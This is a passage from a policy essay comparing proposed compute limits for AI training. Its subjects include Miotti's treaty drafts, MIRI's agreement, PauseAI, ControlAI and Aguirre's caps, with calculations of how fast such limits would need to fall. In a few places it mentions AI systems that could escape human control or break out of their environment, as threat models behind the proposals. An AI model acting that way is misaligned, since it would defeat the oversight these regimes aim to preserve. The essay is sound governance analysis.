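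Most of Epoch AI's compute estimates for recent leading open models are between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A ban at 10^24 would have covered these models from its first day. A threshold at 10^25 would not have covered them until it had fallen for about six months at g = 3, or three months at g = 10.

These lags depend not only on g but also on how much compute open developers buy, how much they learn from closed models and how fast consumer cards improve, so they do not measure g itself. But they show that downloads spread capability faster than home training could. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that whatever appears at the frontier will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. To keep a capability off home computers, stopping a company from training and releasing the first model that has it seems more urgent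 than lowering the limit to hobbyists' level. A strict ban would probably change both g and the lags.

### What would stop the fall

The limit would stop short of home computers if the law set a floor, if progress slowed enough, if the dangerous capability lay well beyond today's models, or if it always needed more compute than a home computer can supply. Lawmakers can choose to set a floor. Nobody knows whether the other three conditions hold, although past measurements give some idea of the rate of progress.

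With a floor F, the threshold in any year is the larger of F and T₀ / g^t, so hobbyists would know that training below F will stay legal. But methods would keep improving after the threshold stopped falling. If the threshold starts at 10^24 with a floor of 10^22 and g = 10, it reaches the floor after two years. Three years later, a legal run of 10^22 would produce what had needed 10^27 at the start, a thousand times the original threshold. A floor is safe only if one of the other three conditions also holds, or if society has adapted to the capability by then.

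If efficiency doubled only every five years (a g of 1.15), a limit starting at 10^24 would take 55 years to reach a home computer. Hernandez and Brown suggested in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that this rate would be a clear sign of a slowdown. Recent data show nothing this slow, but g could be much lower for small runs than for large ones. If g were 10 while the limit fell from 10^24 to 10^22, then dropped to 1.6, roughly the rate for small models trained without help from larger ones, the last part of the fall would take over six years. The whole fall would take more than eight years, compared with 3.3 if g stayed at 10.

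Researchers disagree about whether small runs are at a lasting disadvantage. If new methods generally help large runs most, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the change to transformers, no single value of g can describe the whole fall. In 2024 Ho and colleagues had allowed for improvements that grow with scale, but found almost no support for them in their data. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues seem the better evidence, because they compared the methods directly. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. A lasting limit on compute might then turn research towards small runs, as limited compute already does to some extent in universities. If so, a ban could reduce the disadvantage that keeps dangerous training off small computers.

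The amount of training compute at which AI becomes dangerous may be the most important unknown. MIRI says nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, and calls its own threshold a gamble. It does not think the best models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense. If the danger starts at 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, a limit fixed at 10^24 would be low enough for 6.3 years at g = 3 and for three years at g = 10, and would have to fall only after that. Some of that time would pass before a treaty took effect, which MIRI expects to take one or two years. At g = 10, 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what takes 10^25 to 10^26 today.

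Some lasting minimum must exist, since no method can train a model without computation. The formula can't show whether the minimum for a dangerous capability is above or below 5 × 10^20 FLOP, because it lets the requirement fall forever. In a comment on MIRI's explanation, one reader suggested that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. That is about 28 hours on one H100, or six days on a home graphics card, and the reader concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit so low. The 10^20 figure is a guess with no calculation behind it, but no one has shown that it is wrong. The minimum probably also differs from one danger to another. Heim and Pilz point out that specialised models which predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts could help someone make a biological weapon, and may need little training compute. A general limit would have to fall very far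 to cover such models, and would then also forbid a great deal of harmless training.

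## Plans that lower the compute limit, and who decides

Each of the plans compared here leaves the new limit to people, such as a conference of governments, a board of experts or a national regulator. None lowers it automatically, as the formula T(t) = T₀ / g^t would. Several include Yudkowsky's point that a limit on compute may have to come down as methods improve, but they give little detail on how fast it should fall or what happens to developers who were below the old limit and are above the new one.

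### The argument for lowering the limit

Advocates of a falling limit rely on three premises:

1. A certain level of AI capability is dangerous, whoever reaches it and whenever they do.
2. Training compute shows roughly whether a model has reached that level.
3. The compute needed to reach it falls every year.

If all three are true, a limit that stays still will one day permit a dangerous model, so the limit has to fall.

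The idea of a fixed dangerous level fits some dangers better than others. An AI system that could escape human control and defeat every attempt to stop it would be about as dangerous in 2035 as in 2027, unless people had learned to control such systems. The danger from hacking changes more, because a model that finds flaws in today's software becomes much less dangerous once defenders have used the same model to fix them. For this reason, Heim and Koessler think better defences could justify lowering a threshold slowly or leaving it alone. But a ban on training larger models also holds back defenders, who would no longer get better models to work with. The idea of a fixed dangerous level is therefore more plausible under a strict ban than under a licensing system that lets the most advanced models continue to improve.

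Compute is a rough guide to capability even among models of the same age. GPT-5 and Grok 4 performed about equally well despite a fivefold difference in compute, which equals about eight months of progress at g = 10 and a year and a half at g = 3. No regulator can set a threshold more precisely than that margin. A threshold low enough to keep the most efficient developer from training a dangerous model will also stop others from training models well short of the dangerous level, while one set for the average developer will let the most efficient one reach it. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it answers.

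The evidence that compute requirements are falling is strong, although estimates of the rate vary widely. Nobody can measure the rate for a capability that no model has reached. A board that wanted to prevent anyone from building superintelligence would have to use a rate estimated from past scores on exam questions and programming tasks, without knowing whether it applied.

Even if all three premises are true, the limit may not need to start falling at once. If it starts far below the dangerous level, training methods can improve for some time before any permitted run becomes a threat. Lowering the limit must also be better than the other ways of preventing the same danger, such as the restrictions MIRI and PauseAI propose on research that makes training more efficient, and governments must be able to enforce the lower limit. The argument seems strongest for a ban whose limit starts close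 to the dangerous level, but nobody knows whether any of the proposed limits is that close.

The regulator's workload grows even if a threshold stays the same, because developers keep spending more on compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Lowering a licensing threshold would add smaller models to that total. The forecast matters less for a ban, which would stop most of this growth if it worked.

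### Where the limits start

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, is the fullest legal text for a ban whose compute threshold falls over time. Above the "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, states must prohibit anyone, including their armed forces, from developing, transferring, possessing or using AI systems. Above the "Danger Threshold", initially 10^21 FLOP, anyone who develops or uses a system must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and formal risk estimates. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they use.

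The Danger Threshold matters most for small developers. At the start, a single RTX 4090 would take about nine weeks to pass it. If the member states lowered the threshold tenfold a year, the same card would reach it in six days after one year and in about 15 hours after two. The treaty has no exemption for hobbyists or small models. Its duties also apply to users, so a person who only runs a downloaded model at home could have to meet them.

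Miotti explained the thinking behind the treaty in *Taking control* (2023), a paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. It proposes the same cap of 10^24, which Miotti describes as around the size of ChatGPT. Only a new international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium or MAGIC, could train larger models. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Below the cap but above the danger threshold, a company would have to give a regulator positive evidence that its system poses an acceptably low risk of human extinction. Miotti concedes that experts do not know how to produce such evidence. A regulator that took the requirement literally would have to refuse every licence application, so the ban would in effect start at the danger threshold, which is much lower than the cap.

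He justifies 10^24 by citing GPT-4's high marks in professional exams, forecasts that human-level AI might arrive within a few years, and an old prediction based on the brain's computing power. He adds that most AI development needs far less compute. These reasons support setting some limit soon, but none shows that danger begins near 10^24 rather than at a level a hundred times higher or lower.

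The highest starting limit is a thousand times higher. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes two caps. The first limits the total compute that goes into a model's output, including its training, to 10^27 FLOP, which was more than any AI system had used when he wrote. The second limits the speed of a running AI system to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the full rated speed of 100,000 H100s. A cluster running at that speed would reach the first cap in about 116 days. Developers would have to report their compute once it reached 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

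A proposal on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and rationality, sets two thresholds but gives no numbers. Above the "Frontier" threshold, government or international inspectors would supervise the training run, and part of its compute budget would go to tests for dangerous abilities. Above the "Horizon" threshold, training would be illegal by default.

The Center for AI Policy's model bill requires permits starting at 10^26 FLOP and has a lower tier for "medium-concern" systems. It defines these as systems with a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks, and "initially" includes any system whose final training run used at least 10^24 FLOP. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who objects to the 10^24 figure, quotes these definitions in *RTFB*. The lasting standard is the chance of a dangerous capability, and regulators would apply the compute figure in the meantime.

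The Gladstone report, a 2024 study for the US State Department, gives even less weight to its figures. One of its authors replied to critics that the numbers were only examples, meant to show how a regulator could calculate thresholds that are consistent with one another. He argued that the field was changing too quickly for a report to recommend specific levels. Critics are therefore mistaken if they treat the examples as a proposal to license models of a particular size. The report proposes giving the regulator broad rule-making powers, which could lead to thresholds higher or lower than the examples.

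### What would prompt a cut, and who would decide

Under the 2023 treaty, member states would meet in Geneva a year after it came into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the thresholds. The text states that dangerous AI will need less compute over time because of algorithmic progress and other improvements, such as new prompting techniques. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in AI methods that reduces the compute, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI, or that makes AI more capable.

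This definition is broader than necessary for a compute limit. Software that keeps chips busier saves time and money without changing the number of operations, so it gives no reason to lower a limit measured in FLOP. The breadth may not matter in practice, because no other article of the treaty uses the defined term. The treaty also doesn't specify how far governments should lower the threshold after an improvement of a given size.

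The treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A company could therefore argue that an 8-bit run contains almost none of the operations the treaty counts. The LessWrong proposal avoids this with a conversion table, in which an 8-bit multiplication counts as 1 standard FLOP, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 32-bit one as 1.3. The proposal presents these values as open to change, but any limit that carries criminal penalties seems to need some conversion rule.

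The treaty has no voting rule for changing a threshold. A country with a leading AI company could block any cut if changes needed every government's consent, or leave on six months' notice if a majority could outvote it. Member states would also negotiate the creation of an international agency that would take over adjusting both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build and run human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

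In *Taking control*, MAGIC has that power from the start, although governments would still meet at least once a year to discuss changes. MAGIC would probably know more than anyone else about what a given amount of compute can achieve, but it would also be the only organisation exempt from the limit it sets, so an excessive cut would not restrict its own training. A high threshold permits more dangerous training, and a low one stops more harmless work. The paper reverses these risks, as Miotti says that setting the threshold too low would allow AGI to appear outside MAGIC and setting it too high would delay safe development.

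The LessWrong proposal gives the decision to a neutral international board of experts, which would vote on cuts to the thresholds in response to discoveries that make training more efficient. Between cuts, both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule. The daily increase is meant to prevent a sudden jump in capability at the end of a pause, when developers could use all the chips and ideas they had saved up at once.

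The proposal does not specify the size of the daily increase. Suppose it were 0.1%, or 44% a year, while methods improved tenfold a year and the board cut the thresholds to match. The permitted number of operations would then fall about sevenfold a year. The most capable permitted model would still improve each year, by as much as if methods had stayed the same and the compute limit had risen 44%. After five years, developers could train a model that would have required about six times the original limit at the start. The proposal is therefore a way to slow progress to a chosen speed, whereas a constant-capability threshold aims to stop it at a chosen level.

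A board that waits for discoveries before lowering the threshold might miss many of the gains in efficiency. Patel and Han found that better training data had reduced the compute needed by more than better recipes had, and data tends to improve in many small steps. Companies also keep their best methods secret. Even for a published discovery, the board would struggle to decide how far to cut the threshold, because the saving can grow with the size of the run, as it did with the transformer. A single cut based on the largest runs would be much too severe for small ones.

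Aguirre would have an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency change the limits. In the example in his *Appendixes*, the agency agrees on the limits with member states, where they then become law. The agency could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers offered something like a mathematical proof of safety. He sets no timetable for reviews.

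In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. He writes that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the compute needed for the most capable systems fell at the same rate. At that rate, a cap that started at 10^27 would still take almost 16 years to fall to what one home graphics card can do in a month, compared with 6.3 years at g = 10. Aguirre expects that governments may need to replace the cap with rules based on risk or capability. His cap on running speed would become stricter without anyone having to change it, because as chips got faster, smaller clusters and eventually perhaps single chips would exceed it.

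### How far the limit would lag

Even diligent reviewers would be working with an out-of-date limit most of the time. If reviews take place m months apart and the limit is right on the day of one review, then just before the next it is too high by a factor of

g^(m/12)

With yearly reviews, the limit would be g times too high just before each review, which means 3 times in the slow case, 10 in the central case and 20 in the fast one. With monthly reviews, it would never be more than about 1.3 times too high. Reviewers who meet once a year could instead set the limit low enough to be right on the last day before their next meeting, but it would then be 3 to 20 times lower than necessary on the first day.

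Disagreement over the limit could do more harm than slow reviews. Under the 2023 treaty and Aguirre's plan, the limit stays the same if governments cannot agree to lower it. If g = 10, then after three years of deadlock a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that had needed 10^27 FLOP at the start. The LessWrong limit would also have tripled in that time if it rose by 0.1% a day.

A treaty could reverse this by making the cuts automatic and requiring a vote to stop them. That seems safer if the main fear is that governments will act too late, and it would give developers a timetable to plan around. But a mistaken rate could make the limit far too strict. If the limit fell 20-fold a year while training efficiency improved only threefold, then after three years it would be about 300 times lower than it needed to be.

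### Developers just below the old limit

Because the 2023 treaty bans possession and use as well as training, lowering the limit could make existing models illegal. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP while the limit is 10^24. A year later, governments lower the limit to 3.3 × 10^23 because methods have become three times as efficient. Read literally, the treaty would require the company to delete its model and its customers to stop using it. The treaty has no clause protecting models that were legal when they were trained.

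The argument for lowering the limit doesn't justify applying it to older models. The new limit of 3.3 × 10^23 marks the capability that needed 10^24 a year earlier, and the company's model was below that level when it was trained and is no more capable now. It therefore makes sense to apply each new limit only to training that begins after the cut. The exception would be an old model that has become much more capable through new prompting or fine-tuning methods, which a regulator could identify by testing it.

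The treaty also sets no minimum for the limit and gives developers no right of appeal. Governments would settle disputes with each other by negotiation, while a company or hobbyist would have only whatever remedies national law offered. Under the LessWrong proposal, an organisation whose training run inspectors have paused could appeal for permission to continue. It could also ask for an exemption from the upper limit, but this would need a supermajority of the expert board and the unanimous consent of the participating countries. Neither route allows a developer to challenge a cut itself, and the proposal has no rule for runs already under way when a cut takes effect.

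The LessWrong proposal would not require supervision during training for models below its lower threshold. It does not treat these models as harmless, but suggests that testing could wait until training had finished, provided the model had not yet had contact with people or vulnerable computer systems. As the thresholds fell, some developers of these models would need inspectors present throughout training instead of testing afterwards, which someone training a model at home could hardly arrange.

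Aguirre would regulate smaller models mainly by capability. His licensing tiers depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in only one of these needs no permission to train, while one strong in all three needs advance approval of its safety plan, even if its compute is far below the caps. He would not exempt open-weight models from safety requirements, and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard that can be removed. Under these rules, a small but dangerous model would need a licence even if nobody lowered the caps.

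Aguirre's liability rules depend on compute. The makers and hosts of advanced AI would be liable for any harm it caused, whether or not they were at fault. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its model was below a compute cutoff at least ten times lower than the caps, initially 10^26 FLOP or less. As methods improve, increasingly capable models will fit under that cutoff. The agency would have to lower it along with the main cap, or the exemption would eventually cover the systems Aguirre most wants to deter.

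### ControlAI's move towards banning capabilities

Miotti now leads ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence and whose proposals have come to rely less on compute since 2023. *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024 by Miotti, Dave Kasten and Tolga Bilge, sets out a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The blogger starship006 (2024) lists four conditions its policies were meant to satisfy: no AI that improves other AI, no AI that can break out of its environment, no "unbounded" AI, and a limit on general intelligence to keep systems below superhuman level. The blogger thought these conditions fairly burdensome and the measures needed to meet them likely to be unpopular. Aguirre, who endorses the plan, notes that it uses categorical prohibitions where his own has graduated restrictions.

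ControlAI's 2025 brief for lawmakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, combined bans on capabilities with compute thresholds. In both the British and American versions, developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Data centres would need one if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, about the speed of 100 H100s. Applications that build on a licensed model would need a third type of licence, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability. An AI Safety Board, advised by a scientific group, would define the thresholds and could order a model shut down. The brief calls this arrangement flexible but contains no timetable or formula for lowering the thresholds.

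The training threshold in the brief is ten times higher than the cap Miotti proposed in 2023. A limit that started at 10^24 that year and fell threefold a year would have been close to 10^23 by 2025. The cap and the threshold are not strictly comparable, because the cap is for a ban and the threshold is for a licence. Even so, a group concerned with the same danger raised its main compute figure while training was becoming more efficient, which suggests that it did not mean the figure to track a fixed capability.

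The data-centre threshold leaves room to lower the training threshold later. Running at full speed, a cluster just below the data-centre threshold would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations, but only about four months to perform 10^24. If the Safety Board lowered the training threshold much below 10^24, unlicensed clusters could easily cross it, so the Board would have to lower the data-centre threshold too.

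The 2025 brief could affect small developers more through its prohibitions, which apply at any level of compute. One forbids using AI to build or improve other AI, especially AI whose code people did not write directly. Read literally, this could cover a hobbyist who asks a chatbot to write training examples for a small model, though ControlAI probably did not intend this. The penalties include deletion of the system and criminal prosecution, so a hobbyist would want to know exactly what is prohibited.

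Later campaign documents define the target by what an AI system can do. In December 2025, Miotti called for a ban on AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, from AI Governance Tracker, summarises a 2026 statement for Canadian politicians that describes superintelligence in the same terms. In July 2026, ControlAI also supported a US bill that would let regulators slow, restrict or shut down an AI system depending on the severity of the threat, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from Representative Ted Lieu's office.

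The group's most specific recent proposal is a British bill that it drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. The bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government opposes it, and Parliament is due to debate it on 13 November. Such bills usually have little chance of becoming law without government support, according to *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (MLex, 2026).

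A ban on superintelligence itself does not need a falling threshold, because it applies regardless of how much compute was used in training. But the bill would also monitor and restrict the "precursors" to superintelligence, and ControlAI's current campaign plan, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, also targets "precursor technologies". A developer has to know before a training run whether its model will count as a precursor. If a regulator used a compute threshold to decide this, efficiency gains would make it outdated, like any other compute threshold. ControlAI has made compute less prominent in its campaign, but this does not settle the harder question of where restrictions should begin.

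### The plans compared

| Plan | Starting line | Effect above the line | What could prompt a change | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 treaty draft | 10^24 FLOP; 10^21 for the lower line | Ban; safeguards for developers and users above the lower line | Algorithmic progress and other improvements, such as new prompting methods | Member states, at least yearly; later an international agency |
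| Miotti's *Taking control* | 10^24 FLOP | Ban outside MAGIC | New algorithms and techniques | MAGIC; governments hold talks at least yearly |
| LessWrong proposal | Two lines, no figures | Inspectors supervise training; ban above the upper line | Discoveries that improve efficiency lower both lines; a schedule raises them daily | International expert board, by a rapid vote |
| Aguirre's caps | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP per second | Ban | Better algorithms lower the caps; proof of safety could raise them | International agency with member states; no timetable |
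| ControlAI's 2025 brief | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second for data centres | Licence | New AI developments and risks | National AI Safety Board; no timetable |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | 10^24 FLOP; 10^26 for the higher line | Medium-concern tier; permit above the higher line | The chance that a system acquires dangerous capabilities | Regulator |
| Gladstone report | Examples only | Licence | Rapid change in the field | Regulator with broad rule-making powers |

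## Plans that restrict research so that the limit need not keep falling

Some campaigners want to restrict the research that makes training more efficient, so that governments can leave the compute limit roughly where it is. In the rule T(t) = T₀ / g^t, the limit needs to fall only if g is above 1. If training methods stopped improving, g would be 1, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce the same capability in 2045 as on the day the research stopped.

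No ban is likely to work that well. The table shows how different amounts of remaining progress would affect a limit that stays at 10^24 FLOP. The middle columns show how much more a permitted run could achieve, as a multiple of its original compute. The last column shows how long a constant-capability threshold would take to fall from 10^24 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about what one home graphics card can do in a month.

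| g under the ban | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years | Years to reach a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.6× | 6.7× | 80 |
| 1.25 | 9.3× | 87× | 34 |
| 1.5 | 58× | 3,300× | 19 |
| 2 | 1,000× | 1 million× | 11 |
| 3 | 59,000× | 3.5 billion× | 6.9 |

MIRI thinks a halt might have to last for decades. To keep the total gain over 20 years below tenfold, g would have to stay below about 1.12. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the ban would have to prevent about 90% of each year's progress if g would otherwise be 3, and about 95% if g would otherwise be 10. If a ban only halved the rate of progress, the limit would still have to keep falling, but more slowly.

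Home computers also get faster. If consumer cards kept improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, one card could perform 10^22 operations in a month after about nine years and 10^24 after about 23 years, even if algorithms stopped improving (g = 1). A fixed limit would then come to cover home computers without anyone lowering it. MIRI and PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a global pause in the training of more powerful AI, both propose restricting research on chips as well as on algorithms.

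### MIRI's limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let developers do training runs below 10^22 FLOP without permission. The draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around $1 million, so a 10^22 FLOP run would cost roughly $10,000.

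The developer of a run between 10^22 and 10^24 must report it in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, which would administer the agreement. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, even if the developer is a university in a third country. The agency can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. It can also exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and may let such projects exceed the upper limit under supervision.

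MIRI's draft closes a loophole in Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty, which counts only 32-bit operations. Under the draft, a developer counts the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number of operations in the format it used, whichever is higher. Switching to 8-bit numbers therefore can't bring a training run under the limit.

Under the draft, runs above 10^22 may use only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. MIRI expects the list to contain methods that existed before the agreement took effect. If inspectors found a newer method in the training code, they would have evidence of forbidden research.

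Limiting those runs to approved methods would not stop all progress in them. The draft counts ways of selecting and generating training data as methods, but a developer could use an approved way of generating data to build a larger and better collection every year. So much past progress came from better data that an agency checking only the code for new algorithms could miss much of the remaining progress. Access to the training data therefore matters as much as the list of approved methods. Nobody would check the methods used in runs below 10^22.

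### Why the ban starts below existing models

MIRI set the ban below the training compute of models that companies had already released. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI would like people to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, but it does not know how much compute that allows. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

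Scaling laws cannot be used to determine how much compute would produce a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, because nobody knows what level of prediction error corresponds to either. Scaling laws also hold only if algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI suggests that better predictions might become possible if a halt stopped both from improving. A successful research ban could then also let regulators learn what a given amount of compute can do, without the answer changing each year.

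MIRI also worries that the best models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. It notes that AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Someone who feared job losses more than superintelligence might choose an even lower limit, so that nobody could ever train a model better than those that already exist. MIRI's aim permits some improvement in principle, but MIRI recommends staying below the frontier because it does not know how much improvement would be safe.

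The last reason is to leave a buffer for better methods, but the buffer looks thin. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the ban allows, a gap that progress would close in one year at g = 3 and in less than six months at g = 10. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one to two years after it explained the thresholds, so a permitted run might well match DeepSeek-V3 before the research restrictions began. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, repeats the thresholds six months after the draft. By then, a constant-capability threshold would have fallen from 10^24 to about 5.8 × 10^23 at g = 3, or 3.2 × 10^23 at g = 10. MIRI does not insist on its exact thresholds and expects negotiators to revise them.

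The draft agreement cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below what already exists. MIRI's plan is less strict in this respect because it restricts training but lets people keep using existing models. Lowering the threshold later would therefore not make a lawfully trained model illegal.

### The research MIRI would restrict

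MIRI's case for restricting research starts with the steady fall in compute requirements. It uses the estimate of a threefold fall each year, although its own later estimate of catch-up progress is much higher. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls to a third, so does the size of the group of chips that governments must monitor. The draft requires monitoring of any group with more computing power than 16 H100s. At g = 3, the equivalent limit would be about five H100s after one year, less than one after three years, and after four years a single consumer card a fifth as fast as an H100.

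MIRI's drafters conclude that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers effectively, and think it would be morally undesirable even if it worked. The research ban is therefore partly a way to avoid a limit that governments would have to enforce in people's homes.

Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the saving may have been far bigger in large runs. Steady progress would give governments time to see that the limit was becoming too high, but a jump might give almost no warning. An entirely different approach to AI could need so little compute that no practical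 limit would cover it. A falling limit is a poor defence against either, since an agency can lower it only after learning of the discovery.

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the compute it needs;
- ways to spread training across many places outside monitored facilities, or to get round the thresholds;
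- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The agency's Research Controls division would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which they would have to prevent and could not fund, publish or teach. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

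These rules could affect hobbyists long before the compute limit does. Suppose a student discovers on a home computer how to train a language model with a tenth of the usual compute. Her experiments might use 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which monitoring starts. But the discovery could count as restricted research, and publishing it could be illegal. Under the draft, governments must set up secure channels for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries.

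Software that makes home training more practical is a harder case. The program by Schultheis and Alistarh, for example, uses more of a consumer graphics card's capacity without changing the number of operations a model needs. MIRI gives research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently as an example of what the agency might later restrict. Hobbyists would probably remain free to train small models with known methods, but could lose some freedom to improve those methods and share the results.

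### How the limit could still fall

MIRI does not expect the research ban to stop all progress, so its draft lets the agency lower the thresholds. Under Article XIII, the agency may test any declared model trained within the limits and use the results to revise the thresholds. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in the first year reaches a certain score, and three years later a model trained with 10^23 FLOP reaches the same score. Training has become ten times more efficient in three years, so g is about 2.2. The agency could lower the ban threshold to 10^23 FLOP to keep it at the same capability, or decide that the original limit was low enough to allow for the improvement.

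The agency would also look for new ways to get more out of old models, such as better prompts. Its tests would measure actual progress under the ban, which is better than relying on estimates from years of unrestricted research. But because declared runs above 10^22 may use only approved methods, the tests would show little of what a secret new method could achieve in a hidden run.

The United States and China hold most of the power to change a threshold. The Coalition Technical Body proposes changes through its Director-General to the Executive Council, whose first members are the two countries, and either can veto a change. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change a threshold, the monitored cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The draft is unclear about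 whether a veto could end it sooner.

The emergency power is weaker than it looks, although thirty days is fast compared with the yearly meetings in the 2023 treaty. A developer whose planned run became illegal could wait a month to see whether the United States and China agreed to keep the cut. The Council can dismiss the Director-General, so the Director-General might hesitate to act against the wishes of either country. MIRI points out that the need for agreement protects the treaty from pressure to weaken it, but this rule also lets one country block a cut that the other thinks is urgent.

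Even a partly effective research ban would help if governments deadlocked over lowering the threshold. Over a three-year deadlock, the effective compute of a permitted training run would grow only about twofold if efficiency improved by a factor of 1.25 a year (g = 1.25), compared with a thousandfold at g = 10. A treaty that slows research might stay safe for longer, even if its politics are slow, than one with a good rule for cutting the threshold but no control over research, because the second needs governments to agree to cuts repeatedly.

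Other countries can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they cannot vote on the threshold. Hobbyists and small companies have no formal role. MIRI says it chose the thresholds to exclude most household and personal use, but the draft sets no minimum for them. If the research restrictions failed, the agency could lower the monitoring threshold to the level of a home computer, provided neither country objected. People affected by the change might not see the evidence for it, since the details of the agency's tests would normally remain secret.

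### PauseAI and limits on publication

PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty that would ban the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless developers can guarantee their safety. The version dated 9 October 2024 was still on its website in May 2026. The ban would cover systems with more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. An international agency would also have to approve new training runs above a much smaller size, and PauseAI suggests 1 billion parameters.

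That second figure already covers some home training. By C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model with 1 billion parameters and a typical 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. One RTX 4090 could train it in about eight days at the speed Schultheis and Alistarh measured. PauseAI offers the figure only as an example, but under a treaty that adopted it, hobbyists training such models would need approval from the start, even if the compute threshold never fell.

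In the long-term section of its proposal, PauseAI expects that someone may eventually be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware, but it gives no date. A capability that costs $7 million to train, Heim and Koessler's figure for a 10^25 run, would cost $3,000 after 5.4 years at g = 3, or 2.9 years at g = 10, if chips also get cheaper at the rate they cite. Nobody knows whether the starting cost of a superintelligence would be anywhere near $7 million.

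PauseAI suggests that governments consider limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms, methods for training across many separate computers, and software that gets more out of existing models. It gives the transformer as an example of an algorithm whose publication made later progress possible. It would also consider limiting advances in hardware, including chip design, chip manufacturing and quantum computing. PauseAI's section on these limits does not propose to keep lowering the 10^25 threshold.

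Unlike MIRI's ban on doing the research, a limit on publication would let companies go on improving their methods in private. The most advanced developers might slow down only a little, while people outside those companies would find it harder to catch up. That might keep dangerous training off home computers for some time, but it would also increase the advantage of the companies whose models campaigners worry about most. The separate ban on training more powerful systems would have to restrain those companies, and if it failed, secrecy would make the failure harder for outsiders to notice.

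PauseAI says governments could enforce the limits with the means they use against other forbidden information, such as illegal pornography. The comparison seems weak because a new training method is harder for authorities to recognise than a copy of a known image. A researcher can explain the method in a few paragraphs, in speech or in a short piece of code. A publication ban would probably work better on scientific journals, conferences and large websites than on private messages. It could still slow the spread of a method considerably, because most researchers prefer to obey the law and many depend on public funding.

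### Plan A and open research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, recommends almost the opposite policy on publication. In the scenario, "Plan A", a deal between the United States and China, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will follow it.

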